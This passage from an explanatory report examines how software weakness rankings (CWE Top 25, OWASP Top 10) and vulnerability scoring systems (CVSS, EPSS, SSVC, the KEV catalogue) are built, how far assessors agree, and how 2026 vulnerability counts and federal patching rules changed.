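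The double logarithm isn't obviously right either. In a ranking by expected harm, 4,000 vulnerabilities should count twenty times as much as 200 of the same severity, and the double logarithm removes most of that difference. The severity scores may be a bigger problem, since a scale that stops at 10 can't show that one flaw does a thousand times as much damage as another. Galhardo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how best to combine frequency and severity. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (2020) also found that the top-ranked weaknesses change with the metric. It is safest to read the Top 25 as a list of the most often recorded mistakes, adjusted slightly for severity.

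### How labels move the ranks

MITRE counts vulnerabilities by the weakness that caused them, so each one first needs a label naming that weakness. The organisation that publishes the CVE record, often the maker of the software, usually chooses the label, and many labels are vague or wrong. For the 2025 list, MITRE searched 39,080 records for labels that were too general or didn't match the wording of the description. It flagged 9,468 records and asked the 281 organisations that had published them to check the labels, with suggestions from an AI language model. The organisations responded on 2,459 records, about a quarter of those flagged. Two years earlier, MITRE's own team had reviewed 7,466 records.

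One organisation, which had 1,884 records in the data, often gave a vulnerability both a specific label and the broader label above it. The formula counts every label, so this raised broad weaknesses in the ranking. MITRE therefore deleted the broader label wherever that organisation had used both.

A larger change came from dropping a step that MITRE called normalisation. In earlier years MITRE converted every label to the nearest match in a simplified set of 130 weaknesses and excluded any label with no match. In 2025 it used the original labels. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of improper privilege management, which had 219 records in 2025 and fell off the list. Under the old rule it would have had 633, probably enough to stay on. A general entry for memory errors fell 19 places to 39th, according to MITRE, and four weaknesses became eligible for the first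 time.

MITRE argues, reasonably, that the new labels are more accurate. But these changes in rank don't show that programmers began to make different mistakes, so the 2024 and 2025 ranks are not a reliable guide to trends. Labelling isn't fully consistent within a single year either. MITRE admitted in 2021 that its analysts sometimes chose different labels for the same vulnerability. The ranking may therefore depend on who labels the records, although the formula always gives the same ranking for the same labelled records.

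A ranking is even more fragile when it is based on few records. MITRE also applies the formula to the vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalogue, which attackers are known to have used. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*, operating system command injection ranks first with 20 vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that the ranking draws on only 182 records and the weakness in eleventh place had four. Beyond tenth place, a single record can change a rank, so MITRE publishes only ten. This list reflects actual harm more closely than the Top 25, but a handful of new attacks could change much of its order.

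MITRE released the 2025 Top 25 in December 2025. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), last updated on 28 October 2026, announces no 2026 edition. It announces a new version of the CWE dictionary with 16 more weaknesses and three retired ones, which could change some labels again.

### From teaching aid to audit checklist

OWASP originally presented the Top 10 as a list of vulnerabilities that need immediate repair, according to *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review by the security company NVISO. The categories have since grown so broad that half of them cover more than 30 CWEs, and OWASP now calls the list primarily an awareness document. *OWASP Top Ten*, a set of lecture slides from Radboud University, recommends the list as a first step but warns that it is "not a 'standard'", unlike OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard.

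Companies treat the OWASP Top 10 as a standard anyway. Reflectiz's *OWASP Top Ten 2025* reports that organisations often use it as a baseline for compliance checks and security audits, and that it influences procurement and the questionnaires buyers send to suppliers. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) links each category to specific security controls, so an organisation can match the list to the rules it already follows. The list appeals to companies because even a buyer who knows little about security can ask whether a supplier has dealt with it.

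A claim that an application has addressed the OWASP Top 10 is hard to verify, because no scanner can certify that it is free of "insecure design". MITRE includes the supply chain category in the CWE dictionary (*OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A03:2025*) but prohibits anyone from using it to label a real vulnerability. The ten categories cover only about a quarter of the CWE dictionary, and an auditor who checks only those ten would miss the warning about AI-generated code.

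Janca believes that the OWASP Top 10 has reduced flaws. She says that OWASP publicised problems such as cross-site scripting so well that the industry responded and they dropped off the list. OWASP's description of the 2025 edition doesn't support this, because cross-site scripting is now included in the injection category and server-side request forgery, another of her examples, in broken access control. Cross-site scripting also ranks first in the 2025 CWE Top 25, and MITRE counted over 3,000 more records of it than the year before. That increase doesn't prove that programmers got worse, because the total number of records rose and more of them had labels.

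*Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs in KEV*, a message to the CWE programme's board, lists five weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, that remain top contributors to attacks after 16 years of publicity. These flaws might have been even more common without the publicity, so their persistence doesn't show that it failed.

Where flaws have become rarer, better tools may be much of the reason. NVISO says developers now build on ready-made frameworks that make it almost take extra effort to introduce SQL injection or cross-site scripting. OWASP also thinks standard frameworks are reducing authentication failures. The Top 10 may have encouraged framework makers to add these protections, but we can't tell that from the decline alone.

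A fair test would compare teams that train with the list against similar teams that don't, and count the flaws in what each builds. Janca's experience suggests that teams for the second group might be easy to find. When she arrives at a company to teach and asks who has had any training in secure coding, she almost never sees a hand go up.

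## How is a vulnerability's severity scored, and do assessors agree?

The CWE Top 25 and the OWASP Top 10 both take their severity figures from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, an American nonprofit that supports computer security response teams, maintains CVSS. When FIRST released version 3.1 in 2019, SecurityWeek quoted the system's main goal as a "deterministic and repeatable" way to score severity. The calculation is deterministic because the same answers about a vulnerability always give the same score, but the scores aren't repeatable when assessors give different answers, as they often do.

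### Eight questions and a formula

An assessor scores a vulnerability by answering eight questions, which CVSS calls the base metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives a fixed weight to each possible answer for every metric except scope.

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
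| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access rights must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope is changed), high 0.27 (0.5 if scope is changed) |
| User interaction | Must somebody else do something first? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Can the damage spread beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged, changed |
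| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How far can the attacker read data, alter data or stop the service? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope has no weight of its own, but it determines which version of the formula applies:

Impact subscore = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Impact if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × impact subscore

Impact if scope is changed = 7.52 × (impact subscore − 0.029) − 3.25 × (impact subscore − 0.02)¹⁵

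Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Base score if scope is unchanged = impact + exploitability

Base score if scope is changed = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

Scores range from 0, for a flaw with no impact, to 10. FIRST rounds scores up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

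### How one answer changes the priority

One example is a cross-site scripting flaw in Open edX, a platform for online courses. An attacker sends someone a specially written link, and clicking it runs the attacker's code in that person's browser. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored the flaw as a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges but requires user interaction. It scored the scope as changed because the flaw is in the website but the harm occurs in the browser. It rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as low and the effect on availability as none.

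1. Impact subscore = 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.3916
2. Impact = 7.52 × 0.3626 = 2.727 (the term with the 15th power is negligible here)
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
4. Base score = 1.08 × (2.727 + 2.835) = 6.007, which rounds up to 6.1, or medium

If a second assessor decides that no user interaction is necessary, the last weight in step 3 rises from 0.62 to 0.85 and exploitability rises to 3.887. The base score is then 1.08 × 6.614 = 7.143, which rounds up to 7.2, a high rating. A third assessor might agree with the first that the victim has to click but consider the scope unchanged. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.514, and the total of 5.349 rounds up to 5.4, a medium rating.

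If the company that runs the site repairs high-severity flaws within a week and medium ones within three months, the second assessor's answer makes the repair due nearly three months sooner, even though the flaw is the same in all three cases.

### What 196 assessors answered

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to each score four flaws from a set of eight that included the Open edX flaw. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. For the Open edX flaw, 76% said that user interaction was required and about 60% said that scope was unchanged. If those two answers were unrelated and everyone agreed on the other six metrics, the scores would have been distributed roughly as follows.

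| User interaction | Scope | Score | Severity | Share of assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 5.4 | Medium | 46% |
| Required | Changed | 6.1 | Medium | 30% |
| None | Unchanged | 6.5 | Medium | 14% |
| None | Changed | 7.2 | High | 10% |

Fewer than a third would have reached the NVD's score, though nine in ten would at least have called the flaw medium.

Participants disagreed more about user interaction when the site stored the malicious code and ran it for everyone who opened the page. Only 58% said that this required interaction. FIRST classifies it as requiring interaction in its published examples, because the victim has to visit the page. At 58%, two assessors picked at random would agree about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if each had answered by flipping a coin.

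Participants did no better on Scope. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws where the study examined Scope, about 60% chose unchanged and 40% chose changed, whichever answer was officially correct, so their answers seem to have had little to do with the flaw they were scoring.

Assessors disagreed about attack vector when malicious content arrived over the internet but did its damage in a program on the victim's computer. For one such flaw in Google Chrome, 70% chose network and 30% chose local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, 40% chose network and 60% chose local. The majority choice matched FIRST's guidance both times, but Wunder and colleagues note that the guidance is spread across several documents.

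These results may exaggerate disagreement in everyday scoring. The researchers deliberately chose metrics that experts had called problematic. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas assessments at work usually involve several people. On the other hand, the study didn't analyse agreement on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the metrics for which participants most often said they lacked context.

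Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

### The same people nine months later

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% of these participants gave different severity ratings. That figure appears to include anyone who changed at least one rating, because only 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) were different. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the group had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient, and most of the change looks like noise.

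The rate for typical vulnerabilities is probably lower. Wunder and colleagues repeated the stored scripting flaw and the Acrobat flaw because participants had scored them less consistently the first time. The other two cases were missing precautions, such as failing to hide a server's software version. Under FIRST's rules, something that does no damage in itself should score zero, but fewer than one in ten participants gave either case a zero in the main survey. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a low score.

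Nearly half of the participants agreed that CVSS was too inconsistent, and a large majority said that scores depend on who calculates them, but three quarters still found it useful. One participant called it a "veneer of objectivity" but also compared it to democracy, as the worst system except for all the others. Another liked the questions but disliked the scoring, which is reasonable because the eight answers give a repair team much more information than the score does.

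### Disagreement between organisations

Published scores also vary between assessors. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with those from the organisations that publish CVE records. About 44,000 vulnerabilities had scores from both, and the two scores differed for about 61% of them. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the NVD sometimes accepts a publisher's score without adding its own. If every vulnerability that only the publisher scored counts as agreement, the share falls to 37%.

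Organisations are also inconsistent in their own scoring. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft vulnerabilities in which the description, the type of weakness and the affected product were all identical. Microsoft's answers varied within 75 of these groups, and the NVD's varied within 62.

Some of these differences may be justified, because two vulnerabilities with the same short description can do different damage. Two organisations can also be right to score the same flaw differently. For example, a company that distributes Linux with extra protections switched on may be right to give a flaw a lower score than the original developers do.

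Other differences come from missing information. For a 2019 flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, four organisations published three different sets of answers. Three of them said that the attacker needed no privileges, and the fourth said that the attacker needed low privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack said that it needed high privileges, because it requires full control inside the container. With the official formula, all these answers give scores between 7.5 and 8.6, so everybody would still have rated the flaw as high severity. Disagreement matters most when a score is close to the boundary between two severity ratings.

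Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved. Before 2025, 48% of publishers typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric, compared with 16% afterwards. They suggest that better descriptions may be responsible. But the comparison counts vulnerabilities that the NVD did not score as agreement, so the share that differed would also have fallen if the NVD had scored fewer vulnerabilities.

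### Can tools make scoring more consistent?

*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* tested software that highlights relevant keywords in a vulnerability's description. The 2026 experiment had 389 participants, recruited through online survey platforms. The tool did not consistently make them more accurate, though it helped with some metrics, including scope. It could also make them more confident, which is a drawback where their accuracy didn't improve. Participants did improve with practice.

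Language models have similar difficulties. In *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), five general-purpose models scored more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. They tended to get the same ones wrong, so combining their answers helped only slightly. Missing details in the descriptions could explain these shared errors. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a report that did not state who calls the flawed function. The official label and some of the models' answers reflected opposite assumptions about the attack vector. In that example, reading a single metric differently changed the score by up to 1.4 points.

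Arithmetic errors are easier to fix. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), the severity score an untrained small model wrote matched the score calculated from its own eight answers only 3.4% of the time. Using the calculated score instead raised the model's accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, and training it on past scores raised accuracy to 69.6%. Accuracy here means agreement with an existing label, so a model that learns one organisation's scoring habits can still disagree with another organisation. When Zhang and colleagues tested a model on scores from different organisations, its accuracy on user interaction fell by about 40% for one of them.

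### Where the numbers come from

The formula's weights would need justification even if every assessor gave the same answers. FIRST's working group recorded the metrics of real vulnerabilities and assigned each vulnerability a severity level. It then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those levels. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5 points, so a combination of metrics that it considered high could score anywhere from 6.6 (medium) to 9.3 (critical).

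NIST (2022) checked how well the formula represents the opinions of the experts who maintain it. On average, scores were 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores fully consistent with those opinions, and the largest gap was 0.40. This is good evidence that the formula does what its makers intended, but not that they were right about severity. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 critique by Jonathan Spring and others at Carnegie Mellon University, who objected that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". NIST's result answers only part of that objection, because a formula can closely match expert opinion even if nobody has compared that opinion with actual harm.

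FIRST defends the base score as a measure of severity, not risk. The score assumes a reasonable worst case and leaves out how many customers use the product, how much money a breach would cost and whether lives are in danger. Organisations are supposed to adjust it for current threats and their own systems, but in Wunder and colleagues' study, 56% of participants used CVSS in risk assessments and only 55% used either of the optional adjustments at work.

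Version 4.0, released in 2023, changed several of the disputed questions. User interaction now has three possible answers (none, passive and active), according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Instead of deciding on scope, assessors now rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. FIRST also split attack complexity into two metrics and replaced the method behind the formula. According to its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 sets, and experts ranked the sets by comparing them. The scores therefore still depend on expert opinion, though the experts' comparisons now determine the order more directly.

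We don't yet know whether these changes have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that FIRST's working group spent several meetings after the release clarifying user interaction. Their study and Wunder's both tested version 3.1, which *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the most widely accepted.

### Written definitions and repeat scoring

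INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that version 3.1 was meant to make scoring more consistent by clarifying definitions. Participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues still disagreed while using those definitions. FIRST had already published its answer to the question about stored scripting flaws, but 42% of participants gave the other answer. Since 77% of participants used an online calculator and only about a quarter used the official documents, rulings on hard cases would probably help more if they appeared in the calculator.

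Practicing with shared examples may also help assessors agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters followed the same instructions and worked through two calibration examples before they began. They chose the same severity level as the original assessor in 111 of 120 ratings. This is only modest evidence that calibration helps, because the study had no comparison group without the examples and it is easier to agree on a broad level than on each metric.

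Anyone who publishes scores can measure how consistent the scores are by having a second person score a sample independently and having the first person rescore it months later. This need not take long. Participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey said that an assessment typically takes five minutes, so the 118 repeated ratings would take less than ten hours.

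## Do severity scores pick out the vulnerabilities that attackers use?

Even a CVSS score that every assessor agreed on would describe only how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone will use it. Attackers use about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Most of the flaws they use probably have high severity scores, but so do many flaws that nobody attacks.

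Suppose that 100,000 new vulnerabilities appear in a year and attackers use 1,400 of them. Suppose also that a "high severity" label covers half of the 100,000 and 90% of the 1,400. Attackers would then use 1,260 of the 50,000 labelled vulnerabilities, or 2.5%, compared with 1.4% of vulnerabilities picked at random.

The label is more useful for deciding which flaws can wait. Attackers use only 140 of the 50,000 flaws without it (0.28%), so a repair team could leave the unlabeled flaws until last at fairly small risk, though it would still have 50,000 labeled flaws to repair first.

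### Three alternatives to a severity score

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, trains the EPSS model on past attacks and updates the scores daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the model's inputs: the software's maker, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any public code for attacking it. EPSS doesn't estimate the damage an attack would do. Outsiders can compare the scores with later events, but they can't recalculate them because FIRST keeps the data and the model private.

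The KEV catalogue records attacks rather than predicting them. *Zero-Day Pressure Mounts as Newly Exploited Flaws Jump 20%* (Quinn, 2026) reports that CISA added 245 vulnerabilities in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484. CISA requires every entry to have a clear remedy, which makes sense for a list of repairs but can exclude a flaw that attackers are using and nobody yet knows how to fix.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, is a decision tree that outputs an action. CISA's version has four questions:

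1. Is there no sign of exploitation, a public demonstration of how to attack the flaw, or evidence of real attacks?
2. Can attackers automate the steps from finding a target to breaking in?
3. Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
4. How much does the organisation's essential work depend on the system, and how badly could an attack hurt people? (The two answers combine into low, medium or high.)

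The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and repairing the flaw as soon as possible.

A flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access tools, shows how the label can change. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that an AI agent found the flaw, and that Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. Suppose an assessor judges that attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, and that nobody had published a demonstration on the first day. The tree then gives these labels.

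| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of disclosure, no known attacks | Track | Track | Attend |
| Four days later, attacks under way | Attend | Act | Act |

A university that uses the software to support its work, and where a break-in would hurt nobody, has medium stakes. On the first day it could leave the flaw to its normal repair schedule, but by the fourth day it would need to fix it as soon as possible. A hospital where a break-in could cause permanent injury has high stakes and should have sped up the repair from the first day.

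### Four systems and 600 Microsoft flaws

Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security releases from April to July 2024. The Exploitability Index here is a research tool, separate from Microsoft's index of the same name, that combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with how often attackers have exploited the same product before. The researchers calculated SSVC labels for low, medium and high stakes because the right label depends on the organisation.

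When the researchers sorted the scores into bands, no pair of systems agreed noticeably more often than would be expected by chance. But this test puts EPSS at a disadvantage, because few vulnerabilities have a high chance of being attacked within a month. Most EPSS scores are therefore near the bottom of the scale, while CVSS scores cluster in the upper half. The two systems could rank every flaw in the same order and still put the same flaw in different bands.

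Comparing how the systems order vulnerabilities is fairer, but the agreement was still moderate at best. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Ties made the lists longer than 100, since CVSS had 198 vulnerabilities tied into its top 20 and SSVC had 279 when the stakes were high. Four unrelated lists of those lengths would share two or three vulnerabilities by chance, so an overlap of five is barely evidence of agreement.

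Thirteen of the 600 vulnerabilities, or 2.2%, were in the KEV catalogue. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score of 7 or more, but so did more than half of all 600. Less than 4% of the high-scoring vulnerabilities were therefore listed as exploited, which is less than twice the rate among all 600.

Koscinski and colleagues argue that all 13 vulnerabilities should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them. But a flaw doesn't become more damaging when somebody exploits it, and CVSS was not designed to measure whether attackers are using it.

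SSVC matched the KEV catalogue much more closely, but the researchers had used the catalogue to answer SSVC's first question. At medium stakes, SSVC labelled eight vulnerabilities Act and five Attend, and these were exactly the 13 in the catalogue. The result shows that SSVC's decision tree puts known attacks first, as its designers intended, but not whether it can anticipate new ones.

### Can a low probability be a good forecast?

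EPSS is the only one of the three alternatives designed to predict attacks, and Koscinski and colleagues conclude that it does so poorly. For each of the 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the KEV catalogue, they looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month until CISA listed it. Only 19.9% of the vulnerabilities had ever reached a score of 50% before they were listed, and 8.3% had reached 90%. Another 22.4% had no score before they were listed.

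These figures show that a team that waits for a score of 50% will miss most exploited flaws, but the scores could still be accurate. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on ten of them, the forecasts were accurate, even though none of the rainy days had a forecast above 50%.

The same can happen with vulnerabilities. In this invented example, every probability is exactly right.

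| Probability of exploitation within 30 days | Vulnerabilities | Number that attackers exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 450 | 45 |
| 0.8% | 9,500 | 76 |
| Total | 10,000 | 151 |

Only 30 of the 151 exploited vulnerabilities (19.9%) had a score above 50%, figures chosen to match the share that Koscinski and colleagues found. Yet the first two groups contain only 5% of the vulnerabilities, and a team that repaired them would fix half of the ones that attackers use, ten times as many as if it had picked the same number at random.

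This doesn't prove that the real EPSS scores are accurate. The analysis used each flaw's highest score from up to 43 monthly readings, so many flaws had several chances to pass 50%, and an accurate model should do better over several months than in one. But monthly readings miss any rise in the last few weeks before listing, and EPSS can't score a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone publishes it. Excluding the flaws that never had a score, the share that reached 50% rises to 26%.

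Testing the scores' accuracy means taking all the vulnerabilities with a score of about 10%, exploited or not, and checking whether attackers use about one in ten within a month. Koscinski and colleagues couldn't do this because this part of their study covered only exploited vulnerabilities.

Their comparison with CVSS has a similar problem. They note that CVSS gave exploited flaws high scores more consistently than EPSS did, but CVSS gives high scores to far more flaws of every kind. In the Microsoft data, the three highest EPSS bands that contained any vulnerabilities held only four in total, one of which was in the KEV catalogue. That is a much better hit rate than CVSS's, but four vulnerabilities are too few to settle the matter, and CISA may have listed the exploited one before the researchers recorded its EPSS score. A fair comparison would allow the same number of repairs under each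 system and count how many of them fixed exploited flaws. FIRST released a new version of EPSS in 2025, after the period the study covers.

### A reconstructed power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the electricity to as many as 225,000 customers in Ukraine for about three hours, in the first confirmed power cut caused by a cyberattack. Hellsten and colleagues, from Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin, used a reconstruction of the attacked network to compare scoring systems on the sort of equipment that runs a grid. The real configuration was never made public, so they assumed which hardware and software it contained. Their data have 659 vulnerability records for 27 software products.

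SSVC labelled 621 records Track, nine Track*, 27 Attend and only two Act. Such a short list of urgent flaws might suit a grid operator with a small repair team, but SSVC does not rank the 621 Track records against each other. That large tie is probably one reason SSVC correlated only weakly with the other systems.

EPSS scores were also low. For the 113 vulnerabilities with complete CVSS scores, the median chance of exploitation within 30 days was 3%. Hellsten and colleagues suggest that criminals have little interest in substation equipment because it is hard to make money from attacking it. Since operators keep such equipment for years, the researchers converted each score into a probability for a whole year:

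Probability over 365 days = 1 − (1 − probability over 30 days)^(365/30)

A 3% chance of attack over 30 days becomes 31% over a year, and a 5.5% chance becomes about 50%. So a flaw can be more likely than not to be attacked within a year and still have an EPSS score far below 50%. This conversion assumes that the monthly probability stays the same, which Hellsten and colleagues call naive. EPSS scores change often. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis by Tan and others in which 677 vulnerabilities changed score on an average day. Medium-severity flaws had the highest proportion of increases, which is a reason not to ignore everything below "high".

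Converting the scores doesn't change the order of the vulnerabilities. The EPSS ranking correlated fairly closely with the ranking from IronMiner, Lockheed Martin's own scoring system (0.77), but only moderately with the CVSS ranking. EPSS and IronMiner both estimate how likely an attack is, while CVSS measures severity, so the result is consistent with likelihood and severity being separate questions.

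Hellsten and colleagues also report that IronMiner identifies 87.3% of the high-threat vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue. But Lockheed Martin trained it to predict which vulnerabilities are in that catalogue, and the figure means little without the number of unexploited vulnerabilities that also scored high.

We can't tell from the study which scoring system would have protected the grid. The attackers started with phishing emails, took over the system that manages user accounts and then operated the circuit breakers through the control screens. Hellsten and colleagues measured how far the scores agreed, but they didn't test whether fixing the top-ranked flaws would have stopped any of these steps. They propose two formulas for combining the scores but leave testing them to later work.

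### How much did exploitation grow in 2026?

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November 2026, while another count put the total at 97,664 the next morning. All of 2025 had about 48,000. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, say in *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) that AI models are working through decades of old code in widely used software. Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, then released 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

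Talos argues that few of these flaws are a practical danger. Attackers had exploited only three of the 975 in September. Rosendahl (2026) reports in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that by the end of September the number of CVEs was up 105% on a year earlier, while additions to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue were up 37%.

The gap may be narrowing. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reported that KEV additions had grown by only 13% at mid-year. If CISA's additions in 2025 came at an even pace, additions in the third quarter of 2026 must have been about 85% higher than a year earlier for nine-month growth to reach 37%.

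Other counts have also grown faster than the catalogue. Greig reports that Google found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 66% higher than in 2025. VulnCheck says the share of CVEs that are exploited has held steady at about 1.4%, so if the number of CVEs has doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too.

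These organisations use different evidence and definitions, so nobody can say exactly how fast exploitation grew. The claim that it grew far more slowly than discovery is based mainly on CISA's catalogue, and CISA may still add flaws disclosed in the autumn.

Attackers seem to use flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and finds that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. The comparison is rough because many flaws found with AI are probably not recorded as such. The 1,061 are far too few to account for the increase that Bressers describes.

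Talos expects the surge in vulnerability discoveries to subside. It compares the surge with that of format string flaws, a type of mistake researchers identified in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. AI can also check new code before release, so the supply of old mistakes should eventually run low. This is plausible for existing code, but it depends on programmers using the checks and on AI tools not adding new flaws as fast as they find old ones.

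### NIST stops analysing everything

NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. It analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would prioritise the CVEs with "the greatest potential for widespread impact". It still lists the others, but as "lowest priority", with no date for analysis. It also moved most of the old backlog into an unscheduled group. Vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue were never part of the backlog, because NIST had always prioritised them.

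NIST says that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities and that anyone can email to ask for an analysis. But someone has to suspect that a flaw matters before they will ask. "Lowest priority" describes how NIST orders its work, but a reader could easily take it for a finding that the flaw is minor.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that published the CVE has supplied one. This avoids duplicated work, but it leaves users without a second score to compare with the publisher's. The two scores often differed, and users could see from the difference that a score was uncertain.

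### Deadlines and repairs

CISA created the KEV catalogue in 2021 alongside a directive that required federal civilian agencies to fix every listed vulnerability by a set date. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

In June 2026 CISA replaced those deadlines with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which bases the urgency of a repair on four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the resulting deadlines as three, 14 or 60 days, with the lowest-risk flaws left until the next scheduled upgrade. In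 the most dangerous cases, agencies must also investigate whether attackers have already broken in.

CVSS scores are not among the four considerations. The last three closely resemble SSVC's questions, and CISA publishes the answers for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed. Agencies all start from the same answers, which leaves little room between them for the kind of disagreement that affects CVSS. CISA's assessors could still get an answer wrong, and every agency would then repeat the mistake.

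It is less clear whether listing a flaw makes organisations repair it sooner. Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, cites a Verizon report finding that organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They may have worked more slowly or had more to repair. Neither figure shows what the catalogue achieved, because we don't know how many of these flaws organisations would have repaired without it.

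One way to test whether the catalogue speeds up repairs would be to compare how quickly federal agencies, which have deadlines, and similar organisations without deadlines repair the same flaws, and to check whether the difference appeared only after the deadlines began. Comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones would not be enough, because news of an attack is itself a reason to hurry, and organisations might repair listed flaws faster even if the catalogue had no effect.

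Attackers still find unpatched systems. Rosendahl reports that about a third of the KEV vulnerabilities he counted in 2026 had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. The catalogue can be very useful for these older flaws, because a flaw that attackers have used against one organisation often works against another.

But the catalogue can't protect the first victim, because CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has used it and left evidence. The catalogue also doesn't show how much harm followed. Hinton (2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*) points out that it counts distinct flaws, not attacks or breaches, so a flaw used against one company and a flaw used against thousands each take up one entry.

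Better forecasts could warn some organisations earlier, but not about every vulnerability. According to Rosendahl, 29% of the 2026 vulnerabilities in the catalogue were added to it on the day they were published. Attackers were already using those vulnerabilities by the time there was a public record to score.

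## What errors does ranking risks introduce?

A ranking can mislead even when its data are accurate and the assessors agree. Ranking hazards requires scoring them on a common scale and deciding where one hazard ends and the next begins. Different choices at either step can change the order even when the hazards themselves haven't changed.

### Multiplying levels

Many organisations rate hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. They often number the levels and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Suppose an organisation uses these levels.

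| Level | Likelihood in a year | Deaths if it happens |
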